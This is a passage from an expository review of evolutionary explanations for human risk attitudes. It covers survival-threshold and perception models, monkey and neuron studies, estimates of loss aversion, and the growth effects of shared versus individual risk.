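| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids risk |
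| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks risk |

### Survival as an S-shaped curve

McDermott and colleagues started from the energy budget rule, under which an animal gambles when it expects to fall short of its needs. In their model, a forager needs τ units of food to survive. It gets a random amount from its surroundings, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and can add to this by choosing a safe or a risky option. Without the extra food, its chance of survival is Φ((μ − τ)/σ). The curve of this chance against μ is nearly flat when food is very scarce or plentiful, and steepest where μ equals τ. It looks like prospect theory's value function, with the survival threshold τ as the reference point.

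Suppose the safe option adds p units for certain, while the risky option adds one unit with probability p and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better below the threshold, where the curve bends upwards, and the safe option is better above it.

The two options can also differ in their averages, μᵣ for the risky one and μₛ for the safe one. McDermott and colleagues show that the forager should then gamble when

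μ < τ − μₛ + (μᵣ − μₛ)/(k − 1),

where k is the standard deviation of its total food with the risky option divided by that with the safe one. For example, a forager needs 20 units and gets a variable amount from its surroundings, with a standard deviation of 3. The safe option adds exactly 4 units. The risky one adds 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, which makes k equal to 5/3. The forager should gamble if its surroundings yield less than 14.5 units on average. At 12 units, gambling raises its chance of survival from 9 to 16 per cent, even though it lowers the average amount of food. At 20 units, gambling would cut the chance from 91 to 73 per cent.

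McDermott and colleagues call individuals who switch in this way "prospectors". They expect selection to favour prospectors most where people live close to the switching point and conditions change faster than genes can. Where food is always plentiful, individuals who always avoid risk do nearly as well, and may do better if prospectors sometimes misjudge their situation.

This account explains a reference point, with caution above it and gambling below it, but not loss aversion, because the curve is equally steep on both sides of the threshold. With a standard deviation of 3, one extra unit of food raises the chance of survival from 50 to 63 per cent, and one unit less lowers it to 37 per cent. McDermott and colleagues argue informally that one meeting with a predator can end a life, while few good experiences help as much, but their equations do not include this difference. The model also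 does not explain probability weighting, because its foragers act on the true odds.

Framing effects are also difficult for the model to explain. Rewording a question doesn't change anyone's food supply, so words such as "lose" or "die" would have to trigger a mechanism that evolved for hunger. McDermott and colleagues accept this, and predict that choices about life and death will fit prospect theory better than choices about money. They cite a 1997 study in which people took more risks with lives than with money. However, people did so for gains as well as losses, whereas the model predicts caution over gains. A 1999 experiment by Catrin Rode and colleagues fits the model better. People usually avoid options with unknown odds, but participants preferred them when they needed more than the average outcome.

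### Telling rewards apart

The limits of perception could also explain the S-shape. If the brain can distinguish only a limited number of reward levels, it should distinguish most finely among the rewards that an animal usually chooses between. Robson and Robalino compare this to setting the range of a voltmeter, whose needle barely moves if the range is too high and hits the stop if it is too low.

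In a model that Robson published in 2001, an animal chooses between two rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. A set of thresholds divides the possible rewards into intervals, and the animal perceives only which interval each reward falls into. If both fall into the same interval, it chooses at random and is wrong half the time. With a single threshold that a share ξ of rewards fall below, the chance of a mistake is

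½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)².

With one threshold, the chance of a mistake is lowest, at 25 per cent, when the threshold is at the median. If 80 per cent of rewards fall below the threshold, the chance rises to 34 per cent. With N thresholds, the best arrangement makes a reward equally likely to fall in any interval, and the chance of a mistake is 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine thresholds should therefore be at the deciles, which gives the animal a 5 per cent chance of a mistake.

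Suppose meal sizes follow a bell curve with an average of 100 grams and a standard deviation of 20. The nine thresholds then lie at about 74, 83, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 117 and 126 grams. If a meal's utility is the number of thresholds it exceeds, utility rises by one about every five grams near the average and stops rising above 126 grams. With very many thresholds, a meal's utility becomes the share of meals smaller than it, which traces an S-shaped curve.

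If meals rose to an average of 140 grams with the same spread but the thresholds stayed the same, most meals would exceed the top threshold, and the animal would choose wrongly about 30 per cent of the time. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, describe a simple way for the thresholds to adjust. Whenever a reward falls between two thresholds, both move slightly towards each other. Intervals that receive many rewards shrink until a reward is about equally likely to fall in any interval. In the example, average utility would jump from 4.5 to about 8.5 when meals improved, then drift back to 4.5 as the thresholds adjusted. Psychologists call a similar return of happiness to its earlier level the "hedonic treadmill".

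Robson's thresholds minimise the number of mistakes, but confusing 130 grams with 170 is a worse mistake than confusing 99 with 101. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, minimised the expected loss from mistakes instead. Let f be the density of rewards at some level and n the density of thresholds there, so neighbouring thresholds are about 1/n apart. Two rewards both fall into a given gap with probability about (f/n)², and the loss from confusing them is proportional to the width of the gap. Each gap therefore adds an expected loss proportional to f²/n³. With n gaps per unit of reward, the loss per unit is proportional to f²/n². The total loss is lowest when moving a threshold elsewhere would not reduce it, which requires f²/n³ to be the same everywhere. The best density of thresholds is therefore proportional to f^(2/3).

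For the original meals, this spreads the thresholds like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24.5 grams instead of 20. Utility is still S-shaped, but it flattens more slowly for unusual meals. The smooth shape is less certain than the general principle. *Perception, utility, and evolution* adds further perceptual errors to Netzer's model and finds that the best utility function can then have jumps and flat stretches. It also finds an advantage in being less sensitive to events that are easy to perceive.

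### Happiness with a moving benchmark

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, derived an extreme form of the S-curve from different limits. In their model, happiness has a lowest and a highest possible level, here 0 and 1, and people cannot tell two actions apart if their expected happiness is too similar.

Suppose a forager's best route yields 100 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 98, both with a standard deviation of 20. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 200 pieces, the better route would add only 0.01 to expected happiness. If happiness jumped from 0 to 1 at 100 pieces, the better route would add 0.04, because it reaches 100 pieces 50 per cent of the time and the other route 46 per cent. A jump at 140 pieces would add 0.005. In general, the gap in expected happiness is largest when happiness is 1 for every amount that is more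 likely under the better action than under a slightly worse one, and 0 for all other amounts. When people can detect very small differences, the jump lies at the average yield of the best action.

The jump acts as a reference point, and it has to move when opportunities change. If good conditions tend to last, a forager's previous harvest helps to predict the next one. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvests show how much of a bad result was bad luck. Rayo and Becker therefore derive both habituation and comparison with peers, without assuming that higher rank brings extra offspring. In one version, a neighbour's sudden rise makes people less happy at first, but the effect fades if the gap stays the same.

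These models explain why the reference point moves and why sensitivity is weaker far from it. They don't by themselves explain why gains and losses are treated differently, since a symmetric distribution of rewards leads to a symmetric curve. They also don't explain how the perception of rewards determines choices between gambles. In Robson's model, the animal compares two definite amounts, and with enough thresholds it makes no mistakes, whatever the shape of its utility function.

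### From noisy perception to probability weights

Netzer and Robson worked on this gap with Jakub Steiner and Pavel Kocourek in a paper first circulated in 2021. *Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2022) and *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) describe a person who collects many noisy impressions of a gamble's prizes and then estimates its average value.

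Suppose an impression of a prize is its square root plus some noise, and a gamble pays $1 or $9 with equal probability. A person who keeps the two outcomes separate gets average impressions of 1 and 3, converts them back into $1 and $9, and correctly values the gamble at $5. A person who lumps the outcomes together gets an average impression of 2 and converts it into $4, an error that more impressions do not correct. This second person cares only about the average prize, but appears risk-averse because they have underestimated it.

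When people lump outcomes together, the attention they give each outcome also acts as its probability weight. If impressions are proportional to prizes, and someone gives 14 per cent of their attention to a 5 per cent chance of $100, the gamble will seem worth $14. People who keep the outcomes apart would avoid this mistake, because they would multiply each prize by its true probability.

Paying extra attention to an unlikely outcome can still be useful if its prize is hard to judge. Suppose an outcome has probability p and receives a share s of all impressions, and each impression has a typical error of e once converted back into money. The outcome then adds an amount proportional to p²e²/s to the variance of the estimated value. The total variance is lowest when s is proportional to p × e. If all prizes were equally easy to judge, each outcome's share of impressions should equal its probability.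 But if the typical error for the prize in a 5 per cent outcome is twice that for the others, that outcome should get nearly 10 per cent of the impressions.

Netzer and colleagues explain why prizes in unlikely outcomes should be harder to judge. Precision matters only when two options are nearly equal. Someone choosing between $10 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $100 hardly needs to think. But if the gamble pays $100 with a probability of 8 per cent and $2 otherwise, it is worth $9.84 on average and the choice is close. Extreme prizes therefore tend to have small probabilities in close choices, and S-shaped perception is least exact for extreme prizes.

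Netzer and colleagues prove that S-shaped perception and extra attention to rare outcomes are jointly optimal in a large class of environments. Their proof assumes that our ancestors interpreted their impressions correctly, so distorted choices appear only when people later face risks they do not fully understand. The distortions should therefore weaken with experience and strengthen under time pressure, and Netzer and colleagues cite experiments that fit both predictions.

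Other researchers trace the distortion to how people perceive probabilities, whereas Netzer and colleagues assume that people know them exactly. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) treats decision weights as the brain's best estimates from noisy representations of probability. The usual weighting curve then implies that the brain represents probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. This model fitted data on perception and economic choice more closely than its competitors, but that does not show that selection produced the representation.

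### Capuchins and neurons

If other primates share these patterns, human culture is unlikely to be their only source. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported on capuchin monkeys that traded tokens for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece and, half of the time, added another. A second experimenter showed two pieces and, half of the time, took one away. Both therefore gave one or two pieces at even odds, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter in about 71 per cent of trades. When both experimenters always gave one piece, but one showed one piece beforehand and the other showed two, the monkeys chose the one who showed one piece in about 79 per cent of trades. McDermott and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the biases are innate.

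In 2008 Alan Silberberg and colleagues offered a different explanation, that taking away a piece of apple also delayed the reward, and animals generally prefer food sooner. Their own experiments with monkeys and people supported this account, so the original choices do not clearly show loss aversion. In 2011 the Yale group found that capuchins gambled more when experimenters presented outcomes as losses than when they presented them as gains. This supports the idea that capuchins and people share this reversal in attitudes to risk, but does not show whether it comes from survival thresholds or from perception.

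Recordings from neurons provide more direct evidence about the perceptual account. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz, who inferred two monkeys' utility functions from their choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice. Both functions were S-shaped. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation, responded to unexpected juice in proportions that closely matched these functions.

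Such responses adjust to the rewards available. In 2005 Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Schultz gave monkeys signals that each predicted two possible amounts of juice. The dopamine neurons responded about equally strongly to the larger amount in each pair, although the difference between that amount and the expected amount varied tenfold across pairs. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in comparing options, also became less sensitive to each unit of value when the range of values was wider.

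However, adjustment to a range does not by itself produce an S-shape. In 2017 Aldo Rustichini and colleagues found that neurons in the same region responded almost linearly to value, even where a strongly curved response would have been best. They showed that adjusting to the range is still useful when responses are linear. So there is stronger evidence that neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of rewards than that they match the whole distribution, as Robson's thresholds do.

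### How strong is loss aversion?

Researchers usually measure loss aversion as the ratio of possible gain to possible loss at which people will accept a coin toss. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate was 2.25, so a person would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $225. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average of 1.96, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed a smaller set of data on risky choices and found only 1.31, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.53.

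Individuals can also differ widely from the average. In surveys of about 3,000 Americans, Jonathan Chapman and colleagues found that around half were loss-tolerant, and many accepted gambles that lost money on average. Experts had expected 70 to 90 per cent to be loss-averse. This variation does not rule out an evolved tendency, but it makes it unlikely that nearly everyone shares a single fixed preference.

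Some evolutionary psychologists expect loss aversion to depend on motives. In *Deep Rationality*, Collins discusses the view of Douglas Kenrick and colleagues that loss aversion may reverse in men who are thinking about finding a mate. Failed replications of experiments on mating and risk-taking weaken the case that such thoughts have rapid effects.

Adaptive perception suggests another reason for variation. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart offered people coin tosses in which possible gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. A $10 loss was in the middle of the range of losses, but a $10 gain was only a quarter of the way up the range of gains. People appeared loss-averse, but the effect seemed to reverse when Walasek and Stewart swapped the ranges for another group. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had faced different gambles, and found no reversal when they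 compared only the gambles both groups had seen. It therefore remains uncertain whether loss aversion depends on the range of recent gains and losses.

### The same patterns without risk

If people misjudge gambles because gambles are hard to evaluate, similar errors should appear when nothing is uncertain. Oprea (2022), in *Simplicity Equivalents*, tested this by pairing lotteries with riskless "mirrors". Suppose ten boxes out of 100 contain $25 each and the rest are empty. A lottery pays the contents of one random box. Its mirror pays one hundredth of the total in the boxes, which is always $2.50. Because the mirror has no risk, attitudes to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount.

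Yet participants overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, and did the opposite when the boxes contained losses. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 66 per cent as strong, although participants could not lose money in the relevant choices. People who showed the patterns in one kind of task also tended to show them in the other, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.65. Multiplying the rewards by five or giving more training made little difference.

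Oprea, who published a revised version of the study in 2024, concludes that most of what prospect theory describes is a response to complexity. This is a serious problem for the survival-threshold account, which does not explain why people would misjudge a certain $2.50. The model of Netzer and colleagues explains this mistake better, because a person who averages impressions of many boxes and treats them as one amount will make the same mistake whether the boxes represent chances or shares of a payment. In that case, selection would have shaped perception, and the apparent taste for risk would be an error in using it. But Oprea's participants also seemed to choose imprecise methods consciously, perhaps to save effort, which would not require perception to have evolved in any particular way.

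Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues disputed this finding in 2025, pointing out that 75 per cent of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among the others, typical valuations of mirrors were close to correct, while valuations of lotteries still showed the pattern that prospect theory predicts. If this criticism holds, confusion about the instructions produced much of the similarity between mirrors and lotteries, and attitudes to risk still need an explanation.

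Even on Oprea's figures, about a third of the loss aversion in lotteries did not appear in the mirrors. That third is the best candidate for an evolved preference about risk, but neither the survival-threshold model nor the limited-perception models produce loss aversion without further assumptions.

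## Continuous time, age and heritable risk, 2009–2022

Models of perception and survival thresholds deal with one person facing a gamble. Since 2009 a few economists have returned to the growth of whole populations to check whether selection still favours different attitudes to shared and individual risk in more realistic populations. Robson's 1996 theorem assumes that all members of a generation breed once and then die. But in many species, including ours, parents live alongside their young, fertility depends on age, and good or bad luck can run in families.

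### Shared deaths and impatience

Shared risk may have shaped patience as well as attitudes to gambles. Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. Someone with a rate of 5 per cent a year treats a reward one year away as worth about 5 per cent less than the same reward today. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2009) worked out which discount rate selection favours when the rewards are offspring.

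Suppose a woman can have a child this year or next. If she waits, she may die first, but a child born this year may also die in the meantime. In the basic model both have the same chance of dying, so the risk of death cancels out. By waiting, she still loses a year in which the child's descendants could have multiplied, so the best discount rate equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. When deaths are individual, this is the actual growth rate plus the death rate.

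Shared deaths cancel out in the same way, so they do not change the discount rate for given birth rates. But they slow population growth more than individual deaths with the same average rate, so the discount rate is higher than the sum of actual growth and average mortality. Because the number of human ancestors hardly grew over nearly two million years, birth rates must have been just high enough to make up for all deaths, including those from shared disasters, and selection would have adjusted impatience to those birth rates.

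Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* explains the effect with an extreme case in which a population doubles every year unless a disaster wipes it out. Descendants exist only in histories without a disaster, so people should discount as if the population always doubled.

The theory addresses a gap between estimated discount rates and mortality. The 2008 draft of the article (Robson and Samuelson 2008) cites modern estimates of discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year. Yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers ranges from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at age 60.

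Robson and Robalino show how much of the gap shared deaths could close, using birth rates among the Ache. Women have children from age 15 to 45, with a 15 per cent chance of a daughter each year. (The model counts only females.) Without deaths, the yearly growth factor λ solves

1 = 0.15 × (λ⁻¹⁵ + λ⁻¹⁶ + … + λ⁻⁴⁵),

which gives λ ≈ 1.057, or a growth rate of 5.5 per cent a year. Since the population did not grow in the long run, deaths must have cancelled all of this. Robson and Robalino assume that ordinary accidents and disease kill 2 per cent a year and that rare catastrophes account for the rest. Two kinds of catastrophe would do it.

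| Catastrophe | Growth lost to it per year | One person's yearly chance of dying, from all causes | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population dies, one year in 20 | 3.5 points | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 97 per cent die, one year in 100 | 3.5 points | 3.0% | 5.5% |

In the second case people would discount almost twice as fast as their own risk of death could justify. Robson and Robalino consider a rate of about 5 per cent high enough to cover most estimates from outside the laboratory. They doubt that the higher rates found in experiments measure pure impatience.

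The weak point is how often the catastrophes have to happen. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that, somewhat less than a million years ago, the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for about 100,000 years. This suggests that very severe collapses are possible, but the calculation requires one every century. A single collapse of that size, spread over a million years, lowers average yearly growth by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Losing half the population every 20 years or so is easier to believe, and would also fit Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan's suggestion that hunter-gatherer numbers followed a saw-tooth pattern, since present-day groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year.

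Foragers could hardly save or borrow, but Robson and Robalino argue that selection could still act on their patience because adults fed the young on a very large scale, which amounts to a loan between ages. Foragers also owned a few durable things, such as bows and arrows.

If shared shocks affect some ages more than others, the discount rate can change with age. Robson and Samuelson found that it falls as people get older when the shocks to different ages are equally variable and not perfectly correlated. This decline resembles the present bias that psychologists observe, but it depends on a person's age and not on how soon the reward comes, so it cannot explain why people plan to be patient next month and then change their minds. The discount rate can instead rise with age under other shocks, such as ones that affect newborns according to their mothers' ages.

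### When shared conditions change rates

Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, challenged the contrast between shared and individual risk. They replaced separate generations with continuous time, in which births and deaths can happen at any moment. In the simplest version, individuals can breed from birth and their birth and death rates do not depend on age. If everyone has birth rate b and death rate d in a given year, the logarithm of the population rises by b − d that year. Its total change over a long period is the sum of these yearly amounts, so the long-run growth rate is the average of b − d, and variation around that average does not reduce it.

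Suppose the death rate is always 3 per cent a year, while the birth rate is 6 per cent in good years and 2 per cent in bad years. Good and bad years are equally common. If all individuals share the same years, the population grows at 3 per cent in good years and shrinks at 1 per cent in bad ones. After 50 of each, the natural logarithm of its size has risen by 50 × 0.03 − 50 × 0.01 = 1, so the population is about 2.7 times its original size. If individuals have good and bad years independently, the average birth rate is always 4 per cent and the population grows at a steady 1 per cent, so after 100 years it is also about 2.7 times its original size.

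The population facing shared risk grows less steadily, but selection favours the types with the highest long-run growth, so it should favour the same attitude to shared and individual risk.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of the giant coin. Having one or nine offspring per generation is the same as growing at a rate of 0 or 2.2, the natural logarithms of one and nine. The average rate is 1.1, and steady growth at that rate triples a population each generation, which matches the geometric mean of one and nine. The shared gamble is therefore worth the same in both models. Robson and Samuelson pointed out in 2019 that the models differ in the riskless option they treat as the gamble's average, which is five offspring in one model and a growth rate of 1.1 in the other.

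The appropriate comparison depends on the organism. Microbes that divide every few hours in water whose temperature changes over weeks are close to the continuous model, while birds that lay one clutch each spring are closer to the original one.

Even in continuous time, shared and individual risks again affect growth differently when disasters are sudden. Suppose a population would otherwise grow at 3 per cent a year, but a disaster kills half of it once every 20 years on average. Each individual then has a 2.5 per cent chance a year of dying in a disaster. If individuals faced this risk independently, the population would still grow by 0.5 per cent a year and would be about 150 times its original size after 1,000 years. Because the disasters are shared, they reduce long-run growth by ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5 percentage points a year. The population therefore shrinks by about 0.5 per cent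 a year, typically to about a hundredth of its original size after 1,000 years.

Robatto and Szentes combine both kinds of shared risk in one utility function, with a separate term for each. The term for changing birth and death rates is an ordinary expected utility and treats shared and individual risk alike. The term for disasters is not an expected utility and implies less tolerance of shared risk. In an interview with Becker (2017) in *How We Face Risk*, Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters, and changes in food and water supplies as examples of the other kind of shared risk.

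The distinction between slow and sudden disasters is less natural than it looks, because it depends on which average is used for comparison. An epidemic that halves a population over a year reduces its growth as much as an earthquake that halves it in a minute. The death rate during the epidemic year is 69 per cent, which averages 3.5 per cent a year over 20 years, and individual deaths at that average rate would reduce growth by the same amount. The epidemic therefore seems to do no extra harm when it is compared with its average death rate, while the earthquake seems to do extra harm because it is compared with the average share of people it kills.

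### Growing up before breeding

In their 2019 reply, Robson and Samuelson accept Robatto and Szentes's result but show that it depends on animals being able to breed from birth. They assume that shared conditions change rarely, so the population spends nearly all its time growing at the steady rate for the current conditions, and its long-run growth is the average of these steady rates. Whether shared risk helps or harms depends on how the steady rate responds to what varies. If each increase in fertility adds less growth than the last, shared swings in fertility lower the average.

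A delay before breeding has this effect. Suppose people start having children at 15 and then have them at a constant rate. The growth rate before subtracting deaths equals births per adult times the share of the population who are adults. High fertility reduces that share by increasing the proportion of children.

| Daughters per adult woman per year | Share of the population aged 15 or over | Growth rate before deaths |
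|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 4.8% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 6.1% |

If fertility alternates between long spells at 0.05 and 0.15, growth averages 4.6 per cent a year, compared with 4.8 per cent if fertility stays at 0.10. Individual risk with the same average fertility would also give 4.8 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the difference of about a quarter of a point a year would make the faster-growing population about 12 times as large as the other.

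Robson and Samuelson express the strength of this effect as relative risk aversion towards shared swings in fertility. If z is the growth rate before deaths multiplied by the age at first breeding, it equals

z(2 + z)/(1 + z)².

With no delay before the first birth, z is zero and so is risk aversion, as Robatto and Szentes found. As z becomes large, risk aversion approaches 1, the logarithmic rule of the 1996 model. If women first give birth at 15 and have 0.1 daughters a year, roughly the figures for poorer modern societies, risk aversion is 0.66, so the delay restores about two thirds of the risk aversion in the 1996 model.

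An end to fertility in later life also makes shared risk harmful, though Robson and Samuelson consider the start of breeding more important in a growing population. If all breeding took place at a single age, the continuous model would give exactly the logarithmic rule.

### How shared risk can raise growth

The effect can reverse when only some ages are at risk. Suppose animals breed at ages one and three, with x₁ and x₃ offspring, and none die before age three. The growth factor Λ then solves

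1 = x₁/Λ + x₃/Λ³.

If individuals average half an offspring at each of the two ages, Λ is 1 and the population stays the same size. In a variant of this example, fertility at one age alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 in long spells shared by the whole population, while fertility at the other age stays at 0.5.

| Age at which fertility varies | Growth rate in bad spells | Growth rate in good spells | Average |
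|---|---|---|---|
| One | −12.1% | +12.8% | +0.4% |
| Three | −16.5% | +10.4% | −3.1% |

Shared risk at age three reduces population growth, but shared risk at age one makes a stationary population grow. This is because fast growth makes a population younger. There are 77 three-year-olds for every 100 one-year-olds when one-year-olds breed well, and 127 when they breed badly. Good spells at age one therefore affect a larger share of the population than bad spells do. When fertility varies at age three instead, three-year-olds are relatively more numerous in bad spells than in good ones.

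The example would not work if individuals bred at ages one and two. Even those breeding at age one have to grow up first, and that delay makes shared risk harmful. Changes in the age structure outweigh that harm only if the later breeding age is more than twice the earlier one and accounts for enough of the births.

Robson and Samuelson prove more generally that small, rare shared shocks to fertility raise growth if they affect fertility below a certain age and lower it if they affect fertility above that age. The cut-off is the average of the squared ages at which mothers give birth, divided by twice the average age. Both averages discount later births at the growth rate before deaths.

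They suggest that this could explain why older people move out of the stock market, where all investors share much of the risk. In their model, extra income goes entirely into fertility, so young adults should seek shared risks to income and older ones should avoid them. They cite mixed evidence. One study found that willingness to take risks declines steadily until about 65. Another found that people did not gradually reduce the share of their savings held in stocks, although some older people left the market altogether.

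Applying the reversal to humans raises a more basic difficulty. With the Ache birth rates used to calculate discounting, the formula puts the cut-off at about age 14, before women in that example have any children. The cut-off equals the population's average age only in Robson and Samuelson's simplest case, where fertility is constant from birth. With a realistic childhood, few young adults would gain from shared risk.

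Whether shared variation in deaths raises or lowers growth depends on how it is measured. Robson and Samuelson prove that small shared swings in death rates at any age raise growth, but swings in the probability of survival can lower it. Suppose animals have one offspring at age one and another at age two if they survive that long. In long shared spells, the death rate between the two ages is either 0, so that all survive, or 2, so that 14 per cent do. Growth then averages 29.8 per cent a year. With a constant death rate of 1, 37 per cent would survive and growth would be lower, at 25.2 per cent. If the animals faced the risk separately, with half of them at each death rate at any time, 57 per cent would survive on average and growth would be higher, at 34.0 per cent.

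Robatto and Szentes had argued in an online appendix that shared risk remains neutral with any age structure. Robson and Samuelson show that the two pairs' formulas for growth agree. Shared risk appears neutral because Robatto and Szentes average income over the changing age structure as well as over good and bad conditions. They therefore compare the gamble with a certain income that is higher than the gamble's own average at young ages and lower at old ages.

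### Too little food to breed at all

Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, studied a population with several ages in which extra food brings first increasing and then diminishing returns in offspring. In the simplest case, people need a minimum amount of food to have any children. Selection can then favour arbitrarily strong aversion to a shared risk, even if the probability of a sufficiently bad outcome is very small.

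Suppose a population breeds once per generation, and each parent needs two units of food to stay fertile and has one offspring for every unit beyond that. One type of parent takes a gamble that yields 11 units with a probability of 99 per cent and two units otherwise, so each parent has nine offspring or none. If the parents' outcomes are independent, the type multiplies by 8.9 per generation. If all the parents get the same outcome, the type dies out the first time the gamble fails. Its chance of lasting 100 generations is then 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent. A type that always gets 3.1 units, and so has 1.1 offspring per parent, would eventually replace it.

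Risk aversion is also strong when the bad outcome is just above the threshold. If the number of offspring is proportional to the amount of food c beyond a threshold m, selection on shared risk favours the utility function ln(c − m), which has a relative risk aversion of c/(c − m). This is 2 when food is twice the threshold and 11 when it is 10 per cent above the threshold, and it rises without limit as food approaches the threshold.

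The same threshold encourages individual gambling, as it does for a junco that expects to starve overnight. If everyone in the example had two units, nobody would have children. If they all took separate gambles on none or four units, half would have two offspring each and the population would hold steady. If a single coin toss decided the outcome for everyone, the first bad toss would wipe out the population. Scarcity can therefore favour taking individual risks and being extremely cautious about shared ones in the same population. In species whose adults live for many seasons, one barren year does much less damage, so the length of the shortage matters as well as its severity.

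### Luck that passes from parent to child

In all these models, a newborn's luck doesn't depend on its parents' luck. In *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, Yuval Heller and Arthur Robson dropped this assumption. If a forager tries a new technique that turns out well, its children may copy it and do well too. The risk is still individual, in that one family's luck is largely independent of another's.

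Heller and Robson used the continuous model with no age structure, in which shared and ordinary individual risk are equivalent. Each individual draws a birth rate from a lottery, and newborns inherit their parent's current rate. Each individual independently draws a new birth rate λ times a year on average, so each draw lasts an average of 1/λ years. In their example, the birth rate is 5 per cent a year with a probability of 10 per cent, and otherwise zero. With shared or ordinary individual risk, births add 0.5 per cent a year to the population.

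When luck is heritable, lucky families have more children, who are also lucky, so more than 10 per cent of the population ends up lucky. Call this share p. Births then add g = 0.05p to the whole population each year. The lucky group grows by 5 per cent through births and loses a fraction λ of its members to redraws, but it gains a tenth of everyone who redraws. Its growth rate is therefore 0.05 − λ + 0.1λ/p. Once the shares have settled down, this must also equal g, which gives

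g² + (λ − 0.05)g − 0.005λ = 0.

The positive solution is the long-run growth rate.

| Average time that luck lasts | Share of the population that is lucky | Growth from births per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 0.52% |
| 10 years | 17% | 0.85% |
| 20 years | 32% | 1.6% |
| 50 years | 66% | 3.3% |
| 100 years | 82% | 4.1% |

Heller and Robson prove that growth under heritable risk is always higher than the lottery's average birth rate, and never more than λ below its best outcome. Growth also rises when the outcomes spread further around the same average. In their summary, correlation between parents and children helps a type grow, because success compounds within families, while correlation among members of the same generation can harm it.

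This also explains why the original advantage of individual risk disappears in continuous time unless newborns inherit their parent's growth rate. Suppose each individual reproduces at a rate of 0 or 2.2 per generation, with equal probability. If newborns draw their own rates, the population multiplies by about three, as it would with one shared draw. If they keep their parent's rate until the end of the generation, unlucky founders leave one individual and lucky ones leave nine, so the population multiplies by five.

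Growth is never more than λ below the best outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. If luck lasts 50 years, reducing the chance of the 5 per cent birth rate from one in ten to one in 100 cuts the average birth rate tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, but lowers growth only from 3.3 to 3.0 per cent. A type that takes this gamble will still eventually outgrow one whose members have a sure birth rate of 2 per cent. An even chance of 1 per cent or zero has the same average as the original gamble, but gives growth of only about 0.6 per cent. Heritable risk therefore favours gambles with a small chance of a large gain, which statisticians call positively skewed.

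With diminishing returns to food, the fastest-growing type should still avoid most gambles over food but accept sufficiently skewed ones. Heller and Robson link this to evidence that people are generally cautious yet like lotteries with a small chance of a big prize. Their model doesn't rule out other explanations for this behaviour, such as overweighting small probabilities or contests with only a few winners.

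The advantage can also take a long time to appear. In the example with a chance of one in 100, the gamblers would need about 350 years to catch up with the type that has a sure birth rate of 2 per cent. Small groups may contain no lucky founders. In a band of 30, the chance that everyone starts out unlucky is 74 per cent. Heller and Robson also consider dynasties whose members redraw their luck together. This does not affect growth in an infinite population, but in their simulations it can affect the growth of finite ones.

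### When the 1996 contrast holds

Except for heritable risk, these cases differ only in how long-run growth responds to changes in the condition that varies. If equal improvements in the condition add less and less to growth, shared swings in it lower long-run growth, and selection favours more caution towards shared than individual risk. This happens when each generation breeds once, when animals must grow up before breeding and all adults' fertility varies, when disasters suddenly kill part of the population, and when the risk involves food near a fertility threshold. If growth rises in proportion to the condition, as it does with birth rates in a continuous-time population without age differences, selection favours equal caution towards both kinds of risk. If growth rises faster than in proportion, as it can with fertility at young ages, selection favours more caution towards individual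 risk.

Heritable risk gives individual gambles an advantage, even where shared and ordinary individual risk are equal, if the luck lasts long enough to spread through families.

Humans grow up slowly, suffer disasters and teach their children, so the contrast probably applied to their ancestors in some form. Its strength is much harder to estimate because it depends on how suddenly shared conditions changed and which ages they affected. Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone cannot settle the matter and that the test is whether people prefer individual risks to comparable shared ones.

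## Do people treat shared risk differently?

If shared risk slowed the growth of ancestral populations, people today should like a gamble less when everyone who takes it gets the same outcome, even if their own odds don't change. Under ordinary expected utility theory, people who care only about their own winnings should not care whether the outcome is shared.

Economists call a dislike of sharing the same luck as others correlation aversion. Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny defined it in 1980 by keeping everyone's odds fixed and varying only how often good outcomes coincide. They showed that a person is averse to correlation exactly when an extra dollar is worth less to them the more others have. If one coin toss decides for all and everyone else wins on heads, such a person would rather win on tails.

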